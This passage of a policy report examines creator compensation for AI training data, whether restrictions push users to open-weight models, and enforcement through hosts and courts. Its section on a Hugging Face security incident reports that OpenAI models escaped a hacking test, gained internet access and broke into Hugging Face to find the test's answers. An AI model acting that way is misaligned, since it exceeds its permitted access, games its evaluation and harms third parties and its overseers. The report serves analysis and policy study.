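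An exact calculation for three works requires training seven models, one for every combination except the empty set. Each extra work doubles the number of combinations. Thirty works require more than a billion models, and 300 require more models than there are atoms in the observable universe. An exact calculation is therefore impossible for the billions of pictures in a web dataset, however cheap training becomes.

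### Estimates and their errors

Researchers have found several ways to avoid retraining. Influence functions estimate how a finished model would have changed without a particular training example. *Fast-DataShapley* (2025) describes methods that divide the data into groups and treat each group as one contributor. For image models, *SurrogateSHAP* (2026) replaces retraining with an approximation that needs less computation, and can treat all the pictures labelled with an artist's name as one contribution.

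Other methods compare a model's output with its training data and credit the most similar works. A study for the CSPLA, a French advisory council on copyright, distinguishes these similarity methods from those that look for a causal link by changing the model. Similarity is easier to explain to a judge or an artist, but it can mislead. A generated picture of Tintin may resemble one of Hergé's panels even if the model learned the character mostly from fan drawings.

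Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *What's a Credit Worth?*, tested whether such estimates are good enough to set musicians' royalties. They divided the training data for an audio model into 22 creators' catalogues, removed one catalogue at a time to measure its real effect, and compared the results with estimates from two methods. One method's scores moved in the wrong direction for 6 of the 22 creators, and the other's for 3. Two methods could also rank creators in a similar order but give scores that differed by orders of magnitude. This matters for royalties, which depend on the size of the score, though a ranking might be enough for an award.

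The researchers also worked out when a royalty makes sense for a creator who dislikes unpredictable income. Their formula for the royalty rate is:

*ρ* = *I* / *α*

*I* measures how closely the estimated contribution tracks the real one, from 0 (no information) to 1 (perfect tracking). *α* measures how strongly the creator prefers a steady income. The formula keeps the rate between 0 and 100%. If *I* is 0.2 and *α* is 2, the creator should receive 10% of the revenue credited to the catalogue, plus a fixed fee. As the estimate gets worse, the royalty shrinks towards zero and the fixed fee matters more.

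Zhang and colleagues found that, with current methods for generated audio, fixed fees were best for nearly all the creators they tested. An experiment with melodies and harmonies from 100 catalogues gave a similar result. These were favourable conditions, since the researchers knew exactly what was in the training data and who owned it.

### Dividing the money without measuring contribution

A levy can use simpler measures to divide the money. India's committee would rely on registration, and Drexl would use past payments from collecting societies. A fund could also use web traffic or how much each creator has published.

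| Basis for payment | What it measures | Whom it would tend to favour |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | Who claimed, and for how many works | Publishers with staff to file claims, and people who register junk |
| Amount of data | How much material someone supplied | Prolific creators, regardless of quality |
| Web traffic | How many people visited a page | Large websites and popular subjects |
| Past royalties | Earlier use of a creator's work | Established creators |

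Data volume, web traffic and past royalties do not measure how much a work improved a model. *AME* (2026) argues that dividing money by data volume is easy but ignores differences in value between contributors. Web traffic has a similar weakness, because a little-visited page about a rare bird may teach a model something that a thousand popular pages do not. Anyone who can generate pages or buy visits could also inflate their share, whereas past royalties are harder to manipulate after the fact.

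*Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (Luo, Manzoor and colleagues, 2026) models a platform that sells creators' pictures alongside an image generator trained on them. Without payment for training data, the platform has to keep the weaker creator's pictures selling, or that creator will leave with their data. If the platform shares AI revenue with creators, it can raise the price of human-made pictures and push customers towards the generator. The weaker creator then loses every sale but stays as a supplier of training data.

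In this economic model, both creators earn more with payment than without it, but consumers are worse off. Dividing the AI revenue equally can keep the weaker creator on the platform even if their pictures contribute little. Dividing it by contribution may pay that creator too little to stay. The theory fits stock-photo sites better than open-weight models because it assumes creators can withdraw their data. An illustrator whose pictures helped train SDXL can't withdraw them from copies of the model people have already downloaded.

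### Who pays when the model is free?

A levy on revenue takes a percentage of a company's income from a model, so if that income is zero, the levy is zero. Someone who downloads SDXL and the Tintin adapter can make 10,000 pictures at home without creating any revenue for the levy to apply to.

India's plan would collect a share of developers' revenue, so a hobbyist who earns nothing from a model would owe nothing. The plan would be harder to apply to a large company like Meta, which has given Llama models away while earning most of its money from advertising. A royalty on global revenue would need a rule for deciding how much of that income, if any, comes from AI.

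Open Future's levy would apply only to commercial supply. In an essay for Bot Populi, Keller defends this rule as a distinction between stages rather than types of model, since a developer can train, experiment and publish without paying, and the obligation begins when someone earns money from the result. Keller says this would give researchers and open-source developers much-needed legal certainty. *Copyright challenges in open-source AI development in the European Union* (Drabczyk and Tarkowski, 2026) lists the burden of complying with opt-outs among open-source developers' main difficulties, and the levy would remove that burden for public content.

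The plan also refers to "deemed model access", meaning uses that would count as supplying access to a model even when nobody buys that access separately. A likely example is a company building its own model into a search engine or office program. The model alone may have no price, so the law would need another measure of its use, such as the number of requests. Open Future has not settled on that measure or on exactly which uses of open models would count.

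The same open-weight image model could therefore have different consequences depending on who used it:

| Activity | Would Open Future's levy apply? |
|---|---|
| A developer publishes the weights under an open-source licence | No |
| A hobbyist makes pictures at home | No |
| A cloud company sells access to the model | Yes |
| A company builds the model into a product without charging for it separately | Possibly, as deemed access |
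| A design studio runs the model on its own computers | Probably not, unless the law counts internal use as deemed access |

Copyright damages could apply more directly to a free model, because they don't depend on revenue. In the study of 200 books, Cooper and colleagues warn that an American court might treat a model as a copy of the books it has memorised. Statutory damages can reach $150,000 for each infringed work, and a developer might also have to stop distributing the model. But this would help only the owners of memorised works. The High Court in London has also taken the opposite view of Stable Diffusion's weights. The researchers see no good policy reason for copyright law to treat open-weight models more harshly than proprietary ones.

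A licence could also require payment. OpenUK's *The Commons we have not yet created* (2026) proposes terms that would let people use and modify weights freely, require derivative models to stay open, and return a share of the income from commercial services. That share would help pay for training the next models, so it might never reach the people whose works trained the first one. Collecting it would also depend on derivative models keeping the licence terms, and Xu and colleagues found that they often do not.

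### An illustration of the levy

Suppose companies earn €20 billion a year in the EU from access to generative models. This is an assumption to show the arithmetic, not an estimate of the market. A levy of 1.5%, the top of the range that Mistral's Herblin-Stoop suggested, would raise:

€20 billion × 0.015 = €300 million

If five million creators claimed equal shares, each would receive €60 a year before administration costs. Suppose a third of paid use moves to models that people run on their own computers, and revenue also falls by a third.

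| | Before the move | After the move |
|---|---|---|
| EU revenue from model access | €20 billion | €13.3 billion |
| Levy at 1.5% | €300 million | €200 million |
| Equal share for 5 million claimants | €60 | €40 |
| Equal share for 500,000 claimants | €600 | €400 |

Raising €300 million again would mean increasing the rate from 1.5% to 2.25%. The levy itself would give anyone little reason to move. Even if a provider passed on the whole charge, a €20 monthly subscription would cost 30 cents more at 1.5% and 45 cents more at 2.25%. A much larger fund would take a much higher rate or a far bigger market. At 1.5%, paying five million people €1,000 each would require €333 billion in annual revenue.

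The number of claimants affects each payment more than the loss of a third of the revenue does. A fund for 500,000 professional creators could pay each a useful sum, but it would exclude millions of people who posted photographs, stories and comments that developers also used. If Open Future's fixed share for libraries and other institutions were 20%, the €60 payment would fall to €48.

### Does a levy need to trace works or reach every user?

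Supporters of a levy can reply that it works without this tracing. Keller argues that most of the information used in training can't be reliably traced to particular creators, and that trying would cost too much. Wolters Kluwer adds that voluntary licences raise money only from developers who agree to them, while a levy also covers successful commercial models whose developers refuse.

The levy is a good answer to the problem of proof, because the €300 million in the illustration would be available whether or not a membership test worked. Companies would also still pay on their remaining revenue if some people ran models locally. But the fund's administrators would still need to know whom to pay. Registration would miss creators who had never heard of the scheme and those who could not prove that a picture was theirs, so the levy could compensate many creators but not all of them.

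Tracing may still be useful where there are fewer owners and better records. Keller accepts that licensing may suit music and film better than a general levy. A record company can supply a complete catalogue, and Niu and colleagues' results suggest that testers may be able to detect the use of a large text collection even when they can't identify each item. A developer could pay a fixed fee for the catalogue and leave the company and its musicians to divide the money under their contracts.

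The reply is weaker when local use replaces paid human work. A studio that spends €30,000 a year on freelance illustrators might replace them with an open-weight model run on its own computers. The illustrators would lose that income, but the levy would collect nothing from the studio because nobody had sold it access to a model. If the studio instead bought €1,000 of access to a proprietary service, the levy would collect €15. In both cases, the payment has little connection to the illustrators' loss.

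Governments could collect money from some people who run models on their own computers by charging a levy on hardware, like the copying levies on printers. A 1% levy on a €2,000 computer would raise €20 without anyone monitoring what its owner generated. It would also charge people who bought the computer to edit home videos or play games, and it would not apply to computers people already own.

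## Do people switch to open models when proprietary ones are restricted?

A levy of 1.5% would give few people a reason to leave a proprietary service, but a refusal, a ban or a large price rise might. To switch, they need an open-weight model that is good enough for the task and a computer or cheap host to run it on. If they run the model themselves, regulators can no longer see what they do, and a levy on revenue collects nothing from their use.

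### How far behind open models are

Researchers usually express the gap between open and proprietary models as a lag, the time since a proprietary model first reached the best open model's current score. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares text models from different years on a single index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The leading proprietary model scored 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

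How far open models lag depends on the day of measurement. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. The lag then grew by a day every day because nobody released a better open model.

Other groups, including Epoch AI and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), have found somewhat longer lags. Epoch AI combines many tests into a single index. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the length of the software tasks that open and proprietary models can complete, measured by how long a person would need. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* covers only skills useful for hacking.

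| What was measured | Date of the result | Lag of the best open model |
|---|---|---|
| General capability (Epoch AI) | May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Length of software tasks (Mozilla) | September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| Hacking skills (AISI) | July 2026 | 4–7 months |
| Hacking skills (Barry) | October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| General capability (Raschka) | December 2026 | 3 months |

Tests with public questions may overstate how capable open models are. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds that open models lag proprietary ones by 4–6 months on benchmarks with public questions, but by 8–10 months on those with secret questions, possibly because developers tune their models to the public tests, intentionally or not.

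The number of months by which open models lag proprietary ones doesn't show whether they are good enough for a particular job. According to Mozilla, the best open and proprietary models can both handle software tasks that take a person less than eight hours, and neither can reliably handle those that take more than twelve. A programmer would notice the difference mainly on tasks that take between eight and twelve hours.

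The gap is wider for some office work. Mozilla reports that the proprietary Claude Fable 5 led the open Kimi K3 by 92 Elo points on a test of professional knowledge work. On the usual Elo scale, that lead means Claude would win about 63% of direct comparisons. On another test, which required finding several facts scattered through a million tokens of text, Google's proprietary Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89% and the open DeepSeek V4-Pro scored 41%. A lawyer who searches huge case files therefore has a good reason to stay with the proprietary model.

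An attacker may not need the best model available. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an experiment with Z.ai's open-weight model GLM-5.3. When Firefox's developers published security fixes in the browser's code, the model identified the flaws they had fixed and produced working attacks before users received the update, at roughly $1,000 each. It did this even though its hacking skills were 6–7 months behind those of the best proprietary systems.

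### What runs on a home computer

Small models have improved quickly. Artificial Analysis' *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (April 2026) reported that Alibaba's Qwen3.5 27B scored 42 on its index, the same as OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, at a medium setting. At 4 bits per weight, Qwen's 27 billion weights take up 13.5 gigabytes, and a MacBook can run the model.

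However, the small model did much worse on a test of factual knowledge that penalises wrong answers, scoring −42 against GPT-5's −10. That should concern a student who asks it about medieval history, though it may not matter to someone who only wants a letter rewritten.

Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that a single gaming graphics card costing less than $2,500 could run models as good as the best models from 6 to 12 months earlier. It cautioned that the real lag might be longer because small models are more likely to be tuned for tests. Hugging Face's *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* reports that the top score on the Artificial Analysis index among models that run on a MacBook Pro rose from 10 to 47 in two years. The laptops barely changed, so nearly all the gain came from better models.

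The most capable open models are far too big for a laptop. Even at 4 bits per weight, Kimi K3 would take up 1,400 gigabytes. Mozilla found that the best model that fits on one server scored about 10 points below the overall leader, and the best that fits on one graphics processor scored about 23 points below. Most people who want the strongest open model therefore have to pay a company to host it. That company can keep logs and refuse requests, although it may be less strict than the companies that offer proprietary models.

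For images, audio and video, there is better evidence of which models people can run at home than of how far those models lag behind proprietary ones. In October 2025, Tencent's open-weight image model HunyuanImage 3.0 topped the public ranking on LMArena, where people vote between images without knowing which model made them. The model has 80 billion weights, and Tencent recommended running it on at least three large data-centre processors. Much smaller models such as SDXL run on ordinary gaming computers but produce weaker results.

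Alibaba said in 2025 that one version of its open video model Wan 2.2 could make a five-second clip in under nine minutes on a single consumer graphics card. ACE-Step 1.5, an open music model released in 2026, could produce a whole song in under ten seconds on a similar card, according to its developers. These figures show that home users can generate music and video, but they don't measure whether the results are good enough to replace a paid service.

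### How much people already use open models

The best public data on use come from OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models. Mozilla found that eight of OpenRouter's ten most-used models in August 2026, by number of tokens, had open weights, and that Chinese companies had built seven of them. *OSS models decisively overtook Proprietary models in market share* (2026), a tally of OpenRouter's daily figures, puts the share of open models among the ten largest developers at 40% in March and 60% by mid-June.

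OpenRouter's usage numbers exaggerate how popular open models are with the general public. OpenRouter attracts developers who compare prices, and its numbers don't include people who use ChatGPT directly. One automated coding program can also use more tokens than thousands of people chatting. However, the numbers also leave out people who run models at home, which undercounts the use of open models.

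In another sign of growth, Fireworks, which hosts open models, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day by August, twice as many as OpenAI's API had handled at the end of March (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026, *Are Open Models Catching Up?*). The comparison leaves out ChatGPT and OpenAI's growth over the next five months.

Spending has shifted to open models more slowly than use has. Business Standard (2026) reports that between May and September 2025, open models handled about a fifth of the activity on a platform that Mozilla examined but brought in only about 4% of the revenue. A given amount of activity on an open model therefore earned about a sixth as much as on a proprietary one. If customers switched at those prices, a levy would collect about five-sixths less from their use, even though a company was still selling them access.

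Many developers would not have to learn a new system to switch to an open model. In a survey by Mozilla and the research firm SlashData, 50% of developers used both open and proprietary models, 29% used only open ones and 21% used only proprietary ones. Someone who already uses both can send a refused request to the open model and keep paying for the proprietary one, so they would not show up as a lost customer.

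There are no comparable shares for images, music or video. Many people generate these on their own computers, where no service counts their requests.

### When switching cancels out the benefit

People who switch may do more harm on a system that nobody monitors. A simple model shows when this outweighs the benefit of deterring the rest. Suppose a proprietary service blocks a harmful use. Let *s* be the share of the affected users who switch to an unmonitored model, and let *h* be the harm each of them then does, compared with the average affected user before the restriction. If everyone else stops, then:

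harm afterwards ÷ harm before = *s* × *h*

Restricting proprietary models reduces total harm only if *s* × *h* is below 1, where *s* is the share of users who switch to open models and *h* is the average harm a switcher then does, relative to the average user before the restriction. If half the users switch, for example, the restriction still helps as long as they do less than twice as much harm on average as users did before.

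Take an image service that 1,000 people use to make fake nude pictures of classmates, each causing one unit of harm. The service installs a filter that works. Two cases give opposite results:

| | Few people switch | Most people switch |
|---|---|---|
| Share who switch (*s*) | 20% | 60% |
| Harm per person who switches (*h*) | 3 | 2 |
| *s* × *h* | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Total harm before | 1,000 | 1,000 |
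| Total harm afterwards | 600 | 1,200 |

In the first case, total harm falls by 40%, even though each person who switches does three times as much harm. In the second case, total harm is higher than it would be with no filter.

A small group of users who switch can also undo the benefit of a restriction if they were already the most dangerous. Suppose 900 casual users do one unit of harm each and 100 determined users do ten each, for a total of 1,900. A restriction stops all the casual users, but the determined ones switch to an open model and double their harm to 20 units each. Total harm rises by about 5% to 2,000, even though only 10% of users switched.

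The formula also assumes that people who stay with the proprietary model stop doing harm entirely. If they keep doing a fraction *r* of the harm they did before, the condition becomes *s* × *h* + (1 − *s*) × *r* < 1. In the first case above, a filter that only halved the harm from people who stayed would bring the total back to exactly 1,000.

People who switch may do less harm than before. A fraudster who moves to a weaker model may write less convincing emails, so *h* could be below 1, and the restriction would then reduce harm however many people switched. But *h* could be above 1 if the old provider used to catch many fraudsters. Nobody has good estimates of *s* or *h* for restrictions on generative AI, so the mathematical model is more useful for testing an argument than for predicting what a law would do.

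### Hugging Face's switch during a break-in

The clearest documented case of switching involves people with a legitimate purpose. In July 2026, an automated attacker broke into part of Hugging Face's systems. The company's security team wanted to use AI to analyse the attacker's log of more than 17,000 events.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the team first sent the log to leading models through commercial services. Those services blocked the requests because the log contained real attack commands, and their safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". The team then ran GLM-5.2, an earlier open-weight model from Z.ai, on the company's own servers. The work took hours instead of the usual days, and the stolen passwords in the log never left the company.

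The attacker turned out to be a set of OpenAI's models. OpenAI said the models had gained internet access during a test of their hacking skills and broken into Hugging Face to look for the test's answers.

Hugging Face met all the conditions for switching: it had a refused task, an open model good enough to do it, skilled staff and powerful servers. GLM-5.2 was not the best model available. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found its overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier.

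The incident shows that restrictions can drive legitimate users away, but not what share of them leave. Hugging Face is also not a typical customer, since its business depends on open models. It advised defenders to have a capable model ready on their own infrastructure before an attack, and added that this was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

People still disagree about what the case means for policy. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, says the systems that stopped one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of the safety organisation SaferAI replied that this is overstated because attackers adapt faster than defenders (The Next Web, *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*). A ransomware gang, for example, can change its tactics within a week, faster than a hospital can change its own.

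Providers could make some of this switching unnecessary. OpenMined's *Hugging Face had to leave the commercial APIs* suggests that a customer could prove that a log came from its own systems and an authorised security team was analysing it. The provider could then make a narrow exception. OpenMined develops technology for such checks, so it has an interest in the idea. A check would keep more defenders on monitored services without giving attackers the same access.

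### Attackers, artists and musicians

Criminals use open models too. On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise since September in attacks by people using AI agents. According to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to other models. The agency said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not new in kind.

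This is weaker evidence of substitution than it may seem, because the agency did not report that safeguards had driven the attackers away from proprietary services. The attackers may have chosen open models because of the lower price. They can also keep using a proprietary model through resold access. A ban on open models would not stop this, although the provider could still detect and close the accounts.

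In November 2022, Stability AI released version 2 of Stable Diffusion, which made it harder to copy the styles of named artists and to generate pornography. The Verge's *Stable Diffusion made copying artists and generating porn harder and users are mad* (2022) describes users' complaints. Unhappy users could keep running the older version on their own computers, so they did not need to find another company.

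In October 2025, the music generator Udio settled a copyright lawsuit with Universal Music, agreed to build a licensed service and stopped letting customers download their songs. After an outcry, it gave them 48 hours to save their work. Customers had a clear reason to leave, but there are no public figures on how many did, or on whether they switched to an open model, switched to a rival company such as Suno, or stopped using music generators.

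### What happened after similar restrictions

Researchers have measured switching more carefully after restrictions on other online services. In June 2011 the authorities shut down kino.to, then the leading unlicensed film streaming site in Germany. *Online Copyright Enforcement, Consumer Behavior, and Market Structure* (Aguiar, Claussen and Peukert, 2015) used browsing records from about 5,000 German internet users to compare those who had visited the site with those who had not.

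In the four weeks after the shutdown, former users cut their unlicensed viewing by about 30%, while their use of licensed film sites rose by only 2.5%. Most of their unlicensed viewing therefore continued on other sites. The decline was short-lived. New sites appeared, and the audience spread across several of them, which made the next shutdown harder.

The results were more encouraging for rightholders in Britain, where courts ordered internet providers to block piracy sites. In *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior*, Danaher, Hersh and colleagues (2020) compared people who had often visited the blocked sites with people who had seldom or never visited them. When the courts blocked only The Pirate Bay in 2012, its users mostly went to other piracy sites or got around the block, and they didn't use legal services any more than before. After blocks on 19 sites in 2013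 and 53 in 2014, affected users increased their use of paid legal services by about 7–12%.

The number of sites blocked seems to have made the difference. A user can quickly replace one blocked site, but when dozens disappear together, a Netflix subscription may be less trouble than finding another. A rule that applied to only one AI company would resemble the first British block. Even a rule for every proprietary provider could have the same weakness if it didn't cover open models.

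Several American states have passed laws that require pornography sites to check visitors' ages. *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* (Lang, Listyg and colleagues, 2025) compared Google searches in those states with a weighted mix of states that had no such law. Searches for the largest site that complied fell by 51%. Searches for a large site that did not comply rose by 48.1%, and searches for virtual private networks, which can hide a user's location, rose by 23.6%.

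These percentages don't mean that nearly everyone switched, because the two sites started with different numbers of searches, and a search for a virtual private network doesn't show that anyone used one. Even so, the law clearly moved some demand to a site that ignored it. Honest companies can lose customers in the same way if officials enforce a rule on generative models only against those who are easy to find.

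Of the four examples, only Italy's involves generative AI. At the end of March 2023, its data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country for about four weeks. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compares the hourly coding output of more than 8,000 professional GitHub users in Italy and other European countries.

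Italian developers' output fell by about 50% in the first two business days after Italy banned ChatGPT in 2023, then recovered. Search and network data showed a significant rise in the use of tools for getting around internet blocks. The researchers conclude that people adapted quickly, although they lost time doing so. Open models were much weaker then, so the obvious way to adapt was to reach ChatGPT through another country. Today an Italian developer could download a good coding model instead.

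The studies of film piracy and pornography differ from the AI case in two ways, with opposite effects. A pirate site offers much the same films as the site it replaces, and opening it takes one click. An open model may be worse than the proprietary one, and running it takes a suitable computer and some skill, so fewer people may switch. But a downloaded model, unlike a pirate site, keeps working after its host goes offline, so people who do switch are harder to bring back.

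Licensed film services also became popular partly because they were cheap and easy to use. A generative service that pays creators could keep customers in the same way, if the licences do not make it much worse than the alternatives. Udio's customers complained about losing their downloads, which affected them more directly than whether Universal was paid.

### Why many people stay

Running an open model is still harder than using a website. Among about 1,400 developers in Mozilla's survey, 27% named high computing costs as a challenge, 24% maintenance, and 23% deployment and hosting. Only 17% said the models did not perform well enough. Projects with open models were also 12 percentage points less likely to reach production than those with proprietary models.

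More money does not seem to solve the problem of getting open models into production. According to Business Standard, 53% of professional developers at small companies had done so, compared with only 57% at large ones. Mozilla attributes the difficulty to immature tools and support. A business that depends on reliable service and security certifications may accept a few refusals from a proprietary model to avoid these problems.

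Mozilla's figures on companies may overstate how hard it is for an individual to switch to an open model. Someone who wants a picture for private use doesn't have to serve thousands of customers or pass a security audit, and can wait two minutes for a result.

Most customers also never run into the restriction. Someone who uses a chatbot for recipes has no reason to leave if it refuses to write malware. The popularity of proprietary services is therefore weak evidence about *s*, which covers only people whose use the restriction blocks. Those people have the strongest reason to put up with the inconvenience of open models, although many may be unable or unwilling to.

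The lower quality of open models keeps some of the most dangerous users from switching to them. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest proprietary American models, but its tests showed that the model's safeguards did not stop it from helping to develop cyberattacks. An attacker's choice between a stronger model that may refuse and a weaker one that will help depends on how difficult the target is.

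### How secure is the supply of open models?

People can only switch to models that someone has published, and a few developers supply most of them. Hugging Face (2026) found that the 200 most popular models, about 0.01% of those on the site, accounted for 49.6% of all downloads. Many of the leading text models are Chinese. *The ATOM Report* counts 1.15 billion downloads of Chinese open language models by March 2026, compared with 723 million for American ones. Alibaba's Qwen was the most-used model family.

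Chinese companies publish weights partly to win acceptance abroad. In *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, Uren (2026) cites a Z.ai product director who thought openness was necessary for now to get people to use the company's models. Uren expects the supply of highly capable open models to dry up, because the Chinese government is unlikely to tolerate powerful models whose safeguards anyone can easily remove.

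On 16 October 2026, Beijing proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, the draft would cover the deployment of restricted models overseas, but not foreigners' access to them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. It would exempt technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and simplify licensing for new open-source exports. The commerce ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable.

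The draft would let officials delay or refuse some open-weight releases, but it does not ban them. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) adds that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect. If China blocked foreign downloads of its strongest models but still sold online access to them, some foreign users would move to services run by Chinese companies. A provider could again see these users' requests, but American or European regulators could not easily reach it.

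Raschka's figures suggest that without the Chinese models, Amazon's Ergo would have been the best of the open models compared in December 2026, and open models would have been about six months behind proprietary ones instead of three. If Chinese releases stopped, that lag would grow if American developers did not keep up with the proprietary leaders. The dispute in Washington over Chinese models could also affect the supply, though mostly for businesses.

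Restrictions on proprietary models may also increase the supply of open ones. OpenMined cites reports that American government pressure, which delayed releases by OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026, was pushing some developers towards open weights because nobody can force a provider to switch them off. If so, the same policy would encourage users to leave proprietary models and developers to publish alternatives.

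A halt to new releases would have little effect on people who are content with the models they already have. Someone who generates images of Tintin at home can keep using SDXL as long as they have a computer that runs it. An attacker, however, may need a newer model when software companies fix the flaws that an old one can find.

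## Can the law work through hosts, cloud firms and payment companies?

Most people who use an open-weight model rely on a company for the download, the computing power or both. Each of these companies is an enforcement point, an identifiable party through which a rule can apply to many users. This is the main reply to the claim that nobody can govern open models, because a rule that reaches these few firms does not have to reach millions of laptops.

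| Enforcement point | What it can see | What it can stop | How people avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Training data, and test results before release | The release, and later versions | By using copies that are already public |
| Host | The file, its page, the uploader's account and the download count | Downloads from its own site | By uploading the file elsewhere or under another name |
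| Cloud firm | Customers and the hardware they use, plus prompts if it runs the model for them | Use of the model on its machines | By renting from another firm or buying a computer |
| App store | The app, its description and its developer | Installation through the store | By using a website or a desktop program |
| Payment company | The seller and the payments | Card sales | By accepting cryptocurrency, or giving the model away |
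| Platform where outputs appear | The published picture, song or text | Publication, promotion and royalties on that platform | By disguising the output, posting it elsewhere or keeping it private |
| Chip maker | Buyers, and perhaps a new chip's location and software | Sales, and perhaps some uses of new chips | By using older chips, smuggling or tampering |

### Developers and hosts

A developer decides what goes into a model and whether to publish it, but has little control afterwards. Feng's *Liability of Generative AI for Outputs* therefore proposes exempting developers of open-source models from having to filter outputs or look for specific infringements. Companies that run a model as a service would have to act when a rightholder notified them of an infringement.

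German law already treats hosts of user content in much the same way. They have no general duty to check every upload but must act once they learn of a specific violation. One reason is that a host can often prevent harm more cheaply than anyone else.

*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025), a study from the Oxford Internet Institute, shows how much one host can matter. By December 2024, Civitai hosted 34,439 models that uploaders had tagged "Celebrity", a tag for models that imitate real people, and these had been downloaded 14.9 million times. Not all the people imitated were famous, and one had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

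The researchers also checked 15,349 versions of Stable Diffusion and Flux, another family of open image models, by hand:

| Host | Versions checked | Made to imitate a real person |
|---|---|---|
| Civitai | 10,191 | 1,884 (18%) |
| Hugging Face | 5,158 | 197 (4%) |

About 96% of these imitation models depicted women. Civitai hosted nine in ten of the models, although the study used different popularity cut-offs for the two sites. The counts exclude privately shared models.

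Civitai could enforce a rule when it tried. It banned photorealistic models of minors, and the researchers found none. It also reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models designed to produce child sexual abuse material. Models of adults stayed online partly because the site banned sexual images of real people but did not clearly ban the models that could make them.

Removing an adapter does not stop someone from making another. According to Hawkins and colleagues, this can take as few as 20 pictures and 15 minutes on a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. But many people who would download a finished adapter won't train their own.

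### What happens to a model after a host removes it

*Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026) searched eight hosts for image models advertised for purposes that at least one large host prohibits or restricts. It found 23,947 by the end of May 2026, counting different versions and copies separately. The count is not limited to illegal models, because hosts also restrict some lawful pornography. Of the total, 9,065 were advertised for content that the researchers classed as intellectual property infringement, such as pictures of protected characters.

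About 41% of the models were copies or listings taken from another site. The main site for this was CivArchive, which indexes models from elsewhere and publishes no content policy or takedown procedure. It still offered access to 997 models that Civitai had removed, 12% of the models the researchers found there.

But CivArchive depends on other companies to store the files. Wang and colleagues traced 3,820 of them to 942 collections on Hugging Face, uploaded by 424 accounts. About 80% of these collections had a blank description or none, so a moderator searching for suspicious words would miss them. Hugging Face could break many of CivArchive's links by removing these files from only a few hundred accounts.

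The researchers suggest that hosts share identifiers for the models they remove. One simple identifier is a hash, a short code calculated from a file. Identical files have the same hash, so a host could block exact copies automatically. But changing a single weight changes the hash, so catching altered copies would require model fingerprints, which are less reliable.

### Are a model's weights an infringing copy?

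A host can remove a model under its own rules for almost any reason. To force a removal for copyright infringement, a rightholder has to show that the model file infringes, and courts in Munich and London have disagreed on whether such files do.

GEMA, a German music collecting society, sued OpenAI in Munich over song lyrics. The court ruled that the lyrics were "reproducibly fixed in the models" (quoted in Taylor Wessing, 2025). Users could retrieve them without deceptive prompting, and the judges thought it unnecessary to decide how memorisation works. *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI* (Meese, 2025) explains that the court applied the text and data mining exception only to preparing the training data, not to training the model itself.

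The court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics and storing them on infrastructure in Germany, according to the case summary *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*. Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* suggests that a developer could comply by filtering outputs, buying licences or retraining later models.

Filters would not help with an open-weight model. If other courts followed the Munich reasoning, a songwriter could ask a host to take down any downloadable model that reproduced their lyrics. The developer would then have to buy a licence or publish a new version without the lyrics. Songwriters whose lyrics the model had not memorised would gain nothing from this.

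In London, Getty Images had to meet three conditions in its case against Stability AI, which IRIS Merlin, a European legal database, sets out:

1. Stability AI had imported the model into the United Kingdom, or had possessed or dealt in it there.
2. The model was both an "article" and an "infringing copy".
3. Stability AI knew, or had reason to believe, that it was an infringing copy.

Getty failed on the second condition. The outcome differed from Munich partly because the facts differed. The London judge found that the weights did not store Getty's pictures, whereas OpenAI's model could reproduce the disputed lyrics. Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)* notes that Getty had dropped its claim about the training itself, so the courts also answered different legal questions.

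Neither ruling is final. OpenAI's appeal is pending before the Munich Higher Regional Court, and the case could still go to the EU's Court of Justice. In the British appeal, Getty argues that an article can be an infringing copy without containing an actual copy of the work. Tobitt (2025) reports that a High Court judge gave Getty permission to appeal because the question has "potentially far-reaching ramifications for AI models".

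A win for Getty could affect far more models than the Munich ruling, because Getty's argument does not depend on memorisation. It could cover a model that learned from millions of unlicensed photographs but can't reproduce any of them. A host in Britain would then be at risk once a rightholder's notice gave it reason to believe that a model infringed.

Some takedowns don't depend on either appeal. If the page for a Tintin adapter displays pictures of Tintin, a rightholder can object to those pictures under ordinary copyright law, and the uploader can reply that they are parodies. A host may find it easier to remove the whole page than to settle the dispute.

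### Cloud firms and app stores

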